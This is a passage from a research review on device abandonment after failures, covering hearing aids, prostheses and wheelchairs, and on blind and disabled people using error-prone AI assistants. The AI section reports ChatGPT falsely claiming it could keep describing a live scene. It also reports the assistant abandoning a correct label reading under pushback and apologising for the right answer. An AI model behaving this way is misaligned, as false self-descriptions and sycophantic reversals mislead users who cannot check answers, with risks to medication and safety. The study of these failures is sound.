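One of the three Swedish men had worn his first prosthesis for five years, given it up as too cumbersome and then lived without one for nearly 12 years. This could have been a considered decision or a habit. Learned non-use, a theory from stroke research, describes how such habits form. Some people stop using an arm that can still move because their early attempts failed and they could manage with the other arm.

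*Beyond the Device* (Toda, 2026) applies the idea to artificial arms. A new wearer tries to open a jar with the prosthesis, which is slow and tiring, and the jar slips. The wearer then grips the jar between the knees and opens it with the sound hand. After enough failures with the prosthesis and successes without it, the wearer stops using the prosthesis, even for tasks it could do well. Without further practice, the wearer never finds out whether using it would have become easier. People in Jabban's survey who had practised with a prosthesis reported that using it took less mental effort than at first.

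If this account is right, repairing a device may not be enough to bring its user back, because the fault has already started a habit of doing without it. The user would also need a reason to try the device again and some early successes. The account also helps explain why wheelchair users behave differently, since many of them cannot manage without a wheelchair and so cannot form that habit.

Toda's editorial does not test this explanation in people with prostheses. It cites a survey in which 44% of people who had lost an arm or hand rejected their prosthesis, with no significant difference between those who lost it before 2006 and those who lost it later. That result is evidence against the idea that better hardware alone solves the problem, but it does not show that habit is the cause. Some people may be right that one hand is quicker. Jabban and colleagues interviewed a woman who described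 her prosthesis as a third limb that "kind of bumped into things". Most of their participants had been born with a limb difference and had their own ways of doing things from infancy.

To learn whether people leave a device unused out of habit or sound judgment, researchers would have to improve or repair it and see what happens. If the cause is learned non-use, many people would continue to ignore the device until somebody persuaded them to practise, and would then keep using it. If one-handed methods are really better, practice should make no lasting difference. The Swedish man's return does not settle the question, because he went back to a different kind of arm, and only after his back had begun to hurt from overusing one side.

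### Distrust of the person who recommends the device

Some people lose trust before the device has had a chance to fail. Ritter, Barker and Scharp (2020), in *Using attribution theory to explore the reasons adults with hearing loss*, asked 20 Americans who called themselves non-users of hearing aids to tell their stories. Attribution theory concerns how people explain events, especially whether they see the cause in themselves or in their circumstances. The researchers found four reasons that participants saw in themselves: not needing an aid, stigma, failing to fit it into daily life, and not knowing enough to feel ready. They found five that participants saw in their circumstances: discomfort, cost, the bother of handling the aid, more urgent priorities, and distrust of the professional who had diagnosed the hearing loss or recommended the aid.

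A woman the researchers call Susan thought her hearing test had been too brief. She left unsure whether to believe the result and wanting to see an ear doctor. Another woman, Carmen, came out of the booth thinking she had done very well. The hearing professional told her that she needed hearing aids, that his wife had a similar loss and refused to wear them, and that he knew Carmen wouldn't either. Neither woman went on to use hearing aids. A more reliable aid would not have helped them, because they doubted the advice.

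Half of the 20 participants had never used hearing aids beyond a trial, so their accounts are better evidence about refusing a device than about recovering from its failure. Three others had volunteered as non-users but said they wore their aids for most or all of their waking hours.

One participant, Donna, did go through a failure and a repair. She was allergic to the soft tips of her hearing aids, got an ear infection and stopped wearing them. About a month later, she started again with new hypoallergenic earmoulds. The allergy did not come back, but the moulds hurt and itched, and she stopped a second time. Her case shows that a repair can fix the original problem and bring someone back for a while, but a second problem can still make them stop. A survey taken a month after the repair might have counted her as having resumed use.

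### When stopping is a sound choice

In *Minor Resistance*, Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should not treat use as proof that a device suits someone, or non-use as proof that it doesn't. During eight months of fieldwork at a Seattle non-profit that helps low-income families, many of them immigrants, get assistive technology, they observed 12 consultations and conducted 22 interviews, 13 of them with families. In their view, counting adoption and abandonment assumes that use is always desirable, that non-use is a problem to solve and that people choose freely between the two.

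One mother was afraid to let her three-year-old son use a tablet from his school at home because he might bite it and the family might have to pay for the damage. She thought the tablet worked very well. Another mother chose not to borrow a weighted vest because she was looking after several children alone and might forget to return it. Both women had good reasons, and neither thought the device was faulty.

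Returning to a device can also be a misleading sign of recovered trust. A 22-year-old autistic man who does not speak communicates with his family through gestures, picture cards and simple signs. He finds a tablet slow and barely used the one he brought home for a year. He recently started using it again, mainly so that teachers and other students, who cannot follow his signs, can understand him. His mother would have preferred the school to provide a sign language interpreter.

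Petrie and colleagues set aside "good" abandonment. This criticism goes further, because it also casts doubt on whether the people a survey counts as successes really are. But losing a useful device unwillingly can still do harm. Hsueh and colleagues describe a nine-year-old girl with Down syndrome whose speech was improving while she used a communication device. Her speech therapist stopped using it and worked on spoken language alone. Her mother disagreed but did not want to challenge a professional, so she borrowed a device to use at home. Neither the girl nor her mother had chosen to give up the device, and calling its loss a legitimate form of non-use would not have helped the girl.

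A sensible decision can still leave somebody worse off. The mother who feared a bill for the tablet said she would be more relaxed if she bought one herself. Her caution protected the family's money, but her son got less time with a device she thought was good for him. It helps to ask whether a person would want the device back if the obstacle went away. She probably would, while the man who signs at home would apparently be happy to leave his tablet at school. The same question could separate people who miss a device after it breaks down from people who already wanted to stop using it.

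Hsueh and colleagues heard mostly from parents, so the children's wishes are reported second-hand. Their study is also more about schools, insurers and money than about broken devices. It shows that researchers cannot assume whether people who stop using a device after a failure are making a good choice, but it does not show how often they are.

### Five responses to a failure

After a device failed, people in these studies found a workaround, limited what they used the device for, turned to a backup, complained or abandoned the device. The same person may do several of these in turn. Researchers who survey people only about whether they still use a device will detect abandonment but miss most of the other responses.

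Workarounds include do-it-yourself repairs. Toro and colleagues found that 40% of manual wheelchair users who reported on their repairs had done them at home, compared with 14% of power wheelchair users, whose chairs have more electronics. "You learn to become your own mechanic," one user told Boccardi and colleagues. Another workaround is watching an artificial hand to make sure it keeps its grip, which the wearer has to do each time they hold something.

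Restricted use means keeping the device but limiting how you use it. For *Wheelchair users say private equity is making repairs harder*, Smith went around Boston with a man who had been waiting since February for a repair to a wobbly wheel. He still used the chair but had to remind himself to slow down. This can be appropriate reliance, since a chair with a bad wheel is less safe at speed, but he would still be better off with a new wheel.

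A backup lets someone carry on when a device fails, though often not as well. A wheelchair user in Oregon told Mother Jones about getting by in a "junk chair" while waiting for a simple part, and two of the 12 older people Boccardi and colleagues interviewed had disliked their loaned chairs. Some users have no backup, and Medical Xpress (2012) reported that wheelchair users from racial and ethnic minorities seemed to have more breakdowns and were less likely to own a spare chair.

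People complain when they think it might do some good. The Swedish man with the implanted electrodes had engineers who would look into the problem, whereas some American wheelchair users have had to call their suppliers to remind them to order parts. In Worobey's survey, the most common reason for an unfinished repair was that the supplier had not done the work after the user contacted them. People can also tire of asking. The mother who turned down the weighted vest said the strain of many such small decisions "made me not want to ask for more help". Few complaints may therefore mean that a device works well or that its users have given up asking.

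People can abandon a device so gradually that there is no clear date when they stopped using it. An 88-year-old man told Ritter and colleagues that he had worn his hearing aids consistently for a few years. As his hearing got worse, background noise bothered him more, and he began to take the aids out while dinner was cooking. Later he wore them only when there was something important to hear. By the time of the interview, he never wore them.

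## Trials of support, training and repair

The 88-year-old man who began taking his hearing aids out while dinner was cooking gave them up over several years. A clinic that had stayed in touch might have noticed and adjusted the aids. To find out whether such contact keeps people using a device, researchers need trials that compare people who get the support with similar people who do not. Most available trials concern hearing aids, and they usually begin when someone gets a new aid, before there is any failure to recover from.

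### Support for people with hearing aids

*Interventions to improve hearing aid use in adult auditory rehabilitation* (Barker, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2016) is the broadest summary. It was written for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and covers 37 randomised trials with 4,129 participants, most of them over 65. The trials tested extra help such as information, listening practice, home exercises or follow-up by telephone and email. Barker and colleagues found no evidence that any of it led people to wear their hearing aids for more hours a day.

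One trial did find that interactive videos increased the share of people who wore their aids at all. Some of its 167 participants received the videos after their fitting, and they were 1.06 times as likely as the others to be wearing their aids in the first 12 weeks (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.12, where 1.00 means no effect). If 90 people in 100 would have worn their aids without the videos, about five more would wear them with the videos.

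The trials were poor at detecting a modest effect, so their results are not strong evidence that support fails. Seven trials, with 1,297 participants, enrolled only American veterans and serving military personnel. Of the other 30, 28 had fewer than 100 participants. Only six trials, with 287 people in total, followed anyone for a year or more, so the review provides little evidence about people who stop using their devices after several years. Barker and colleagues rated the evidence on use as low or very low quality.

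Support did reduce the difficulties that people reported from their hearing loss. In 15 trials that combined teaching with a change in how the clinic delivered it, the reduction over the following months was about a quarter of a standard deviation. So people may cope better even if they don't wear their aids for more hours each day, and a trial that measures only hours of use would miss this benefit.

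Some people don't wear their hearing aids because they forget. Ismail, Armitage and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the I-PLAN Intervention to Promote Hearing Aid Use*, tested two cheap remedies on 240 first-time users at a British hospital. All of them received a card about the benefits of wearing an aid. A quarter also had to write a plan by completing a sentence such as "When I have finished brushing my teeth, then I will wear my hearing aids". Another quarter were told to use the hearing-aid box as a reminder, for example by leaving it next to the bathroom mirror. A third quarter got both the plan and the reminder, and the rest got only the card.

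Six weeks later, people who had written a plan said they wore their aids 81.0% of the time in situations where they had trouble hearing, compared with 71.8% for people without a plan. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). The reminder seemed to reduce use. People who had it reported wearing their aids 73.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for those who did not (d = 0.24). Ismail and colleagues suggest that people relied on the box to remind them, or disliked it as a sign of ageing.

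The hearing aids also recorded how long they were switched on, but these logs showed no overall difference from either the plan or the reminder. People with a plan averaged 7.7 hours a day and people without one 7.8. Across the four groups, however, average use was 8.5 hours with either the plan or the reminder alone, 7.0 with neither and 6.9 with both. The two remedies may interfere with each other, but with groups of about 50 people and many outcomes tested, this pattern could also be chance.

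The reports and the logs may both be accurate. The questionnaire asked only about difficult situations, so somebody who wore the aids more in restaurants and less at home could report an increase that the log would not show. But people who have just written down a promise may also overstate how well they kept it. Either way, we can learn little about abandonment from the trial, because only four of the 207 people who returned the questionnaire said they never wore their aids. In an earlier trial, audiologists delivered the information, plan and reminder in person, and the researchers found no significant difference in use or benefit.

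Meijerink, Pronk and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of a Web-Based SUpport PRogram (SUPR) for Hearing Aid Users*, followed 343 people aged 50 or over who had bought hearing aids from a Dutch chain. They randomised 70 shops, so everyone at a given shop got the same service. Customers of 36 shops received a booklet and 17 emails over about six months, with videos on handling the aids and managing conversations. The programme made no difference to the main outcome, which was how often people used helpful conversation habits, such as asking others to repeat themselves.

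When the emails ended, people in the programme reported using their aids slightly more than the others did, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.5). That gain had disappeared six months later. They were also 0.3 points more satisfied with their aids, and this difference remained a year after the programme. People can therefore stay more satisfied with a device without continuing to use it more.

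The programme also raised people's confidence in harder tasks such as troubleshooting by 5.3 points out of 100, and this gain lasted too. It could matter when an aid fails, because someone who knows how to find the fault has less reason to stop using the aid. But Lee and See treat confidence in one's own skill separately from trust in the machine, and Meijerink and colleagues are unsure whether 5.3 points makes a practical difference. The participants also knew which service their shop was offering before they agreed to take part, and they reported all the outcomes themselves. Only 35% of those in the programme opened videos on communication or adjustment from at least two of the emails.

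Some trials have come closer to dealing with faults. Kang, Han and Kim (2026), in *Additional interventions for enhancing the quality-of-life of older adults using hearing aids*, reviewed 12 randomised trials with 892 participants, including the Dutch one. In one of them, from 1994, clinicians telephoned hearing-aid users from time to time to ask about whistling, discomfort or trouble handling the aid. They talked people through simple faults such as dead batteries and booked appointments for the rest. The calls had little effect on quality of life, which was the subject of the review. In another trial, with 50 people, a self-affirmation exercise reduced anxiety about ageing, but the increase in hearing-aid use was not statistically significant.

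Extra help may matter more to people who would otherwise have none. Live Well News' *Over-the-counter hearing aids worked better for older adults* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shandong University that gave 322 adults aged 50 and over non-prescription hearing aids. Over the following year, people who set up the aids themselves reported less benefit than those who got help from their family doctor or a remote audiologist. In the British and Dutch trials, by contrast, a professional had already fitted the aids for the comparison group and explained them, so an additional programme had less to improve.

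Calvert, Broome and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to improve hearing aid use in adult auditory rehabilitation*, expect to finish an update of the Cochrane review by February 2027. They will give priority to results from more than 52 weeks after the start, and count anyone who wears an aid at least once a week as a user. They also plan to combine reported and logged hours, which the British trial suggests is risky, though they will check for differences if there are enough studies. Their outcomes include unsolved problems with the aid and complaints about the support, but not trust.

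### The FAMOUS trial of structured follow-up

The largest test of follow-up is a British trial called FAMOUS (Follow-up And Monitoring Of new USers). In *Hearing Aids, Research and Public Involvement*, Leverton, Oliver and colleagues wrote that they expected results in December 2026. In late November, the trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN (2022) still listed it as ongoing and gave no results.

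The design appears in Munro, Armitage and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a cluster randomised controlled trial comparing structured Follow-up And Monitoring*. They randomised 36 National Health Service (NHS) audiology services to provide either their usual care, which includes the offer of a follow-up 6 to 12 weeks after the fitting, or a structured programme with four steps:

1. At the hearing test, the patient and the audiologist choose situations in which the patient wants to hear better.
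2. At the fitting, the patient gets a checklist and diary and writes a plan of the "when I do this, then I will put in my hearing aids" kind.
3. Seven days later, the clinic telephones. It invites back anyone who wears the aids for less than an hour a day or has a serious problem such as discomfort.
4. After six weeks, the patient and the audiologist review the plan and change it if necessary.

The telephone call is the step most relevant to recovering from a failure. Munro and colleagues point out that patients with a problem generally do not ask for a follow-up appointment, even though many of the problems that make people stop using their hearing aids are easy to solve. An audiologist can often help when an aid hurts, is too loud or makes the wearer's own voice sound strange. The call would also give people a chance to report a fault and hear about free repairs, which might have helped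 some of the patients in Chile. But it would come too early to help anyone whose aid broke months later.

The main outcome is how many hours a day people say they wear their aids 12 months after the fitting. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 1 to 1.5 hours. They originally planned to enrol 23,400 patients and expected a fifth of them to answer the question at 12 months. They later cut the target to 10,800 and enrolled 11,733. If a fifth of those answer, the trial will have about 2,350 answers, half as many as originally planned.

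The loss of precision is smaller than that suggests, because patients of the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so each additional patient from a clinic adds less information than the one before. The smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would rise from about 1 hour to 1.1 hours if all 36 services stayed in the trial and the more favourable of the protocol's assumptions about this resemblance held. Leverton and colleagues mention that some services withdrew, which would make the loss larger.

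A low response rate could also bias the result. Leverton and colleagues list low completion of the main outcome measure among the trial's difficulties, although redesigning the questionnaire pack raised returns by about 10%. People who have given up their hearing aids may be less inclined to answer questions about them. Iwahashi and colleagues suspected this of their absent patients in Brazil. If the structured programme made unsuccessful users more willing to reply, it would look less effective than it was.

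If patients in the structured programme report wearing their aids for at least an hour longer, that would be much better evidence for follow-up than anything in the 2016 review, because it would come from thousands of people a year after their fitting. But it would not show which of the four steps had helped. Some of the difference might also be in what patients report rather than in how long they wear their aids, because the programme includes a written plan, which raised reported use but not logged use in the I-PLAN trial.

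If the two groups are about equal, the margin of error will matter. A result that ruled out a gain of even half an hour would suggest that the additional steps are not worthwhile for most patients. It would not show that clinics could drop follow-up, because the trial excluded services that offered none, so the comparison group had some too. A result compatible with both no gain and a gain of an hour and a half would not settle whether the additional steps are worthwhile.

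Neither result would show whether people regained trust after a problem, because the researchers are not measuring trust. The seven-day call also identifies people in difficulty only in the structured programme, so those who came back to the clinic can't be compared with a matching group under usual care. The planned interviews with 60 patients may show how some felt about returning, but not whether the call was responsible.

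### Trying an artificial arm at home

A device that works well in a clinic can disappoint at home. Resnik, Borgia and Acluche (2017) studied this in *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm*. The DEKA Arm is a powered prosthetic arm with six grips and a motorised wrist, and many wearers control it by moving their feet. Participants first trained with it in a laboratory, and those who could use it safely and independently could then take it home for up to 12 weeks. Thirty-two people finished the training and 18 finished the home trial.

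After the training, 16 of those 18 wanted to have a DEKA arm in future. After using it at home, 12 did, four were unsure and two did not want one. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and without a comparison group we can't tell whether home use caused it. A lack of skill probably wasn't the reason, since the number who rated their own skill as excellent rose from six to nine. Of the 16 who had their own prosthesis, 14 thought the DEKA arm worked better overall, but 14 preferred the weight of their own.

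Results from the 14 people who finished the training but not the home trial may be more relevant to abandonment, and Resnik and colleagues treat withdrawal from the study as a rough substitute for it. At the end of the training, these people were already less satisfied with the arm overall, rating it 5.0 out of 7 compared with 5.8 among those who went on to finish. They also rated its hardware as less reliable, at 4.6 compared with 5.7, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Since the researchers compared the two groups on dozens of items, a few differences would appear by chance. Some of the 14 may also have wanted to continue but not qualified for the home trial.

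This study also has a little evidence about people who might be returning to a prosthesis. Eight of the 32 participants were not using one when they joined, and only two of the eight finished the home trial, compared with 16 of the 24 who already used one. Some of the eight may have given up a prosthesis in the past, and others may never have had one. The six who didn't finish may have found learned non-use hard to reverse, or they may already have had good ways of managing with one hand. The arm was new and more capable, so even the two who finished had not necessarily regained trust in anything that had once failed them.

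Resnik and colleagues recommend a trial at home as well as in the laboratory before anyone prescribes the arm. That seems sensible, because it lets a person turn down an unsuitable device before a funder has paid for it. It would reduce abandonment partly because fewer people would get the arm.

### Wheelchair training and check-ups

Wheelchair researchers have tried to prevent the failures themselves. *Wheelchair Servicing for Older Adults* (Mhatre, Dumm and colleagues, 2025) reports that maintenance checklists and training have improved what users know and do, but have yet to prevent failures in everyday use. Its evidence includes a randomised trial of group training for people with spinal cord injuries. Inspections by professionals look more promising. The paper also cites a 2004 randomised trial in which Hansen, Tresse and Gunnarsson reported fewer accidents and better maintenance among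 users whose wheelchairs had active check-ups.

Without randomisation, servicing can look harmful. Mhatre and colleagues studied ten older people in Mexico City and found that those whose wheelchairs were maintained more often reported more failed parts (r = 0.67). Probably people maintain a chair more often once it starts to break, or heavy use leads to both maintenance and failure. Tightening bolts and pumping up tyres is unlikely to have broken the chairs. Ten people are also too few for a reliable estimate.

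If check-ups do prevent failures, they give users fewer reasons to lose trust. They might also help someone whose wheelchair has already failed. The older users who had become afraid to stand up because their brakes might slip could reasonably relax if a technician tested the brakes and found them sound. But they might stay wary for months, and accident counts would not show this.

### Preventing non-use and restoring trust

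Most of this research is about preventing non-use. A new hearing-aid user who receives a plan and a telephone call may never have distrusted the aid. If she is still wearing it a year later, the support may have helped her form a habit, learn to change the battery or get a sore earpiece adjusted. Someone who put his aid away after it went dead during a funeral needs the fault repaired and a reason to believe it won't happen again. The same call might also help him, but a trial that pools people like him with hundreds of new users who have had no such failure cannot show whether it did.

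The best trial evidence on confidence supports only a narrow claim, that teaching people about their hearing aids can make them more confident in handling them and more satisfied for at least a year. This evidence comes from secondary outcomes of the Dutch trial, whose main outcome showed no effect, and probably few of the participants were recovering from a breakdown. Satisfaction is correlated with continued use, and Phillips and Zhao found a correlation between abandonment and having no say in the choice of device. Both correlations are sensible guides to practice, but neither shows that changing people's satisfaction, or consulting them more, would bring them back after a failure.

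The accounts of the three Swedish men with implanted electrodes are more direct evidence of trust returning after repeated errors than anything in the trials. However, there was no comparison group, and the men credited their renewed trust to a prosthetic arm that made fewer mistakes.

The belief that clinics should follow up every new hearing-aid user rests largely on clinical opinion. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence found no relevant studies of monitoring and follow-up in new users and recommended a trial. NHS guidance later suggested that routine follow-up was not required. Munro (2023), who leads the FAMOUS trial, told audiologists to keep offering it, calling it "both necessary and recommended". This advice is defensible while the evidence is missing, since a follow-up appointment costs little and a patient with a painful aid may not ask for one.

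## Studies of disabled people using AI tools that make mistakes

When Be My AI or a similar app, such as Microsoft's Seeing AI, fails, it usually still gives an answer, and the wrong answer is as well phrased as a right one. A blind person who hears a false description of a tin may therefore have no reason to suspect it. Physical faults are easier to notice, since a wheelchair with a broken wheel wobbles, and a hearing-aid wearer with a painful earpiece knows that something is wrong whether or not he asks for help.

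Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that designers of AI assistants have overlooked this difference. They collected 778 tasks from 417 publications on technology for blind people. About 35% of the tasks involved reading and 34% getting around safely. In both, the user often cannot verify the answer, and a mistake can be harmful, such as a misread medicine label or a crossing wrongly described as clear. They do not measure how often users miss such errors. Diary studies come closer to measuring this, because researchers can later compare each photo with the app's output.

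### How often the answers were wrong

*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* covers 60 diary entries from six blind or low-vision people. On average, they rated their trust in the answers at 3.75 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.15. Of their 80 questions, 15 got wrong answers and 5 got partly correct ones. One person asked the app how much Tylenol to take. Another was setting up a braille printer, and the app described nonexistent braille labels on the ink cartridges.

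Those 60 entries are a sample from the two-week study that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues later reported in full, so the full study's nearly identical averages (3.76 and 4.13) do not independently confirm the earlier ones. The full analysis also shows where the errors were. The app's first description of a photo contained nothing false in 91.8% of entries, but its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, the app answered only 311 (56.6%) correctly and completely. The 22.2% error rate is a share of all 549 questions, including 81 that the app refused, ignored or failed to process. Of the 468 answers that people received, 26% contained something false.

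Reading text was the most common request and had the most errors. Of the app's 118 answers to questions about text, 54 (46%) were at least partly false, including some that gave the wrong cooking time or the wrong dose of a medicine. The app refused to read some text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was too unclear to read, it tended to give a confident-sounding answer anyway. Users therefore could not judge from an answer or a refusal whether the photo was clear enough to read.

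The high trust ratings were partly deserved, despite the many errors. People gave one rating per diary entry, and in about a third of entries they asked no questions, so those ratings concern only the first description, which was nearly always accurate. The same research group had run a similar diary study with an older app that could describe photos but not answer questions. Average trust in that study was 2.43 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.07 for the newer app when its result is converted to the same scale. The newer app's descriptions were also more accurate. But this compares two studies of two apps, so it doesn't show that anybody regained trust in an app after it made errors.

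One woman in the newer study gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers because they had so often been right. This saves effort and may be reasonable for simple descriptions, but she may then miss errors that might have made her more careful.

All of these figures come from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Users would then have less reason to check, so the remaining mistakes could be harder to catch.

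### Poor photographs and self-blame

A user who learns that an answer was wrong may still not know why. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used tools such as ChatGPT, Be My AI and Seeing AI. When something went wrong and the stakes were low, participants often blamed their own camera angle or lighting. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said. Sakib and colleagues call this a self-blame bias and argue that it shields the AI model from criticism, though six interviews are too few to show how common it is.

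These users are partly right to blame their photos. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four AI models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of products in clear photos. Its accuracy fell to 75% when photos were blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed, and to 69% when they had more than one flaw. At these rates, if half of a user's 200 photos were flawed, the model would make about two mistakes on the clear photos and 25 on the flawed ones. A user who blamed the photo for each mistake would nearly always be right that it was flawed.

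Garg and colleagues kept only photos in which a sighted person could identify the product, so a human helper would have found the necessary information. The errors therefore stem partly from the model's difficulty with the kind of photo that blind people often take. The model would also do worse than 75% on the flawed photos people take in daily life, because the researchers excluded photos that nobody could make out.

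Self-blame affects what people do after an error. Someone who thinks they took a bad photo will probably take another and trust the app as much as before. They also have less reason to complain to the maker. The Swedish man with implanted electrodes instead blamed his new hand when it opened by itself, and he asked the engineers to correct it.

Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind or low-vision people who regularly used AI tools to describe images. On average, they were between "slightly" and "somewhat" confident that they could tell why a photo was not good enough, and only six were very or extremely confident. Some apps warn users about a poor photo, but one respondent complained that "you have to tell someone how to fix it."

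The error they reported most often was an accurate description that left out something important. One person wanted to know whether a pack contained pork chops or neck bones, but the app identified it only as meat. That user at least knew what was missing. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, ten blind or low-vision people listened to scripted descriptions of three-dimensional computer models, asked questions and made copies in clay. The descriptions gave them a general idea of each object but not enough detail to specify a change to it, partly because they could not ask about features they did not know existed. Checking the accuracy of every statement in such a description would not reveal what it had left out.

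### Live video

Live video avoids some of the problems with photos because the user can move the camera while talking to the AI. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested it with eight blind or low-vision people. Each spent about two hours on tasks such as sorting spray bottles, finding an umbrella and looking for a lift, with two researchers nearby for safety. ChatGPT did well when the answer was in clear view. It correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it helped another tilt a wrapper to reduce the glare.

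ChatGPT did badly when the scene was changing, and it also made false claims about its own abilities. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice bottle he was about to rotate. It agreed, then said nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round. Another man suspected that it would only describe things when he asked a question. ChatGPT told him it could describe what it saw as he moved, but it described one view and then nothing more as he panned the camera. "See? It's lying to me," he said. Participants adapted by asking repeatedly, and one woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it.

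ChatGPT also asked blind people to check things by sight. When one woman wanted to know the ingredients listed on a seasoning bottle, it told her what such seasonings usually contain and asked whether she could read the label. Several participants told it they were blind, but this seldom changed its advice.

The tool's voice made its errors harder to judge. One participant said it sounded so human that it gave "a false sense of security". Its tone stayed cheerful and encouraging even when it sent people the wrong way, and another participant worried that it would tell someone to keep going as they were about to step off an edge. Some participants said they would not rely on it, but they had used it for only one session, in unfamiliar places. The study does not show whether, with more use, they would have learned where it could help them.

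### How blind people check an answer

Alharbi and colleagues studied how blind people verify and contest AI errors in *Misfitting With AI* (2024), which predates most of the studies described here. According to later researchers' summaries, people used their other senses or asked a sighted person, but still found many errors hard to detect. The newer studies give a better idea of what each method demands of people and how reliable it is.

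The simplest check is to take another photo. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed takes three or four from different angles and believes the app if it says "bottle" three times. If a quarter of photos produced an error and the errors were independent, three wrong answers in a row would happen less than 2% of the time (0.25³ ≈ 0.016). But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a curved label from one angle may also misread it from the others. Taking more photos also takes time. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 63% of people usually needed two or three photos to learn what they wanted to know about a product, and about half said this took two to four minutes. At that rate, ten products would take 20 to 40 minutes, before any extra photos to confirm the answers.

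Asking the app again takes only seconds, but the reply is weak evidence of whether the first answer was right. Another of Sakib's participants liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and be told that, on a closer look, it was maroon. Chang and colleagues recorded a woman holding up two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, whose scent ChatGPT named correctly. But when she asked, "Are you sure it's not peppermint citrus?", it changed its answer and insisted that the label read peppermint citrus. When she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, it apologised for having misspoken and thanked her for catching the mistake. Because the apology was for the correct answer, anyone who trusted the app more for admitting an error would have been misled by both the new answer and the apology.

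A barcode is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the AI model's reading of the label. One user scans the barcode first, then checks whether the app's description matches. This works for packaged goods, though people have to find the barcode, which one of Garg's respondents called "a game of hot and cold". The barcode on a tin of beans also won't usually give the date on the lid.

Many blind people also have a second app. Around three quarters of Garg's respondents used Be My AI, and 70% used Seeing AI. Agreement between two apps is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. In 2025 both were believed to run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family or comparable models, so they may have shared some weaknesses. Researchers have also tried showing people several different descriptions of the same image.

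Users can check an AI tool's description by touch, hearing or smell, which are free and don't depend on the camera. A woman with little sight in Chang's study found a building's entrance by walking towards the light that ChatGPT described while listening for people coming in. But many errors can only be caught by sight. An app told one of Garg's respondents, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, that a tin of pears was peaches. Touch would not have revealed the error, because tins of the two fruits feel the same.

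Asking a sighted person is usually the most reliable method, but it has drawbacks that the others do not. Aira, a service with trained interpreters, cost about $65 a month at the time of Chang's study, and free volunteers are not always available. People may also want to keep what they are asking about private. In Garg's survey, 56% of respondents said they would use mainly or only AI when personal privacy mattered most. "If I ask a human, someone will know," one wrote. More than half said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

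Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs the time and effort of checking. One of Sakib's participants roughly follows this rule, double-checking medicine but not caring whether a can is Coke or Pepsi. But to use this rule well, people need to know how often the app is wrong, and they only know about the errors they have noticed. Not everyone treats medicine as a special case. Among Garg's respondents, 53% preferred human help when safety mattered most, but 45% would mostly or always use AI to read a medication label. Some had learned of errors late, including one person who called the pharmacy after realising that a prescription was taking too long to finish.

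Most of these methods work only if there is still time to check. Sakib and colleagues point out that an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps, may send a message or complete a purchase before a blind user learns that an early step went wrong. They recommend that agents ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. That would help only if the request gave the user enough information to judge the action.

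### Technical advice

Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who used both AI tools and online forums to solve computer problems. Users can check some AI answers by trying them. For example, if an AI tool gives a keyboard command for inserting a table, the user can press the keys and find out whether a table appears.

Bad advice from an AI tool still slows users down. Participants described made-up information, contradictory suggestions, broken links to tutorials, and instructions such as "click the green button", which are useless to someone using a screen reader. When a command does nothing, the user may not know whether the advice was wrong or they followed it incorrectly, just as someone may wonder whether their photo caused a tool's error.

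Forum members have often solved the same problem a blind user is facing, but their replies are scattered. In one discussion that Kodandaram and colleagues reproduce, a possible solution comes early, but important caveats and objections come only after several unrelated posts. Going back to a search engine is also slow. Kodandaram and colleagues cite research in which blind people spent an average of 106 seconds on a page of search results, compared with 36 seconds for sighted people. A blind user may therefore keep asking an AI tool they don't fully trust because the alternatives take longer.

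### Assistants that ignore a disability

People with other disabilities can often see at once that an AI assistant has made a mistake. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Five had told an assistant about a physical limitation that it then ignored. When one of them, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. Another, who cannot stand, had told an assistant about their spinal muscular atrophy, and it warned them not to stand up too quickly after taking a medicine.

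These errors took almost no effort to check, and participants were mostly annoyed. Four people corrected the assistant and carried on. Nobody reported that they had stopped naming their diagnosis because of such an error. Repeated errors, however, wore people down. After one assistant learned that its user had caregivers, it added a reminder to have them loosen the bottle cap every time it suggested a glass of water before bed. The user gave up correcting it and now scrolls past that line.

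One participant, who is blind and has several other disabilities, objected more to the AI's apologies than to its mistakes. "I don't want your apology, I want your advice," they said. One person's irritation doesn't show that apologies fail in general, but an apology does take up the user's time without supplying the missing answer.

Other errors were harder to notice. One wheelchair user received incorrect information about accessibility. A claim that a restaurant has no steps, for example, sounds plausible, and the user may not learn that it is false until they arrive. Five participants checked this kind of claim, or the formatting of a document, before relying on it, usually by asking someone they trusted. How hard it is to check an AI's answer therefore depends on the error as well as the disability. A wheelchair user can dismiss advice to take a walk but can't inspect a distant restaurant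 any more easily than anyone else.

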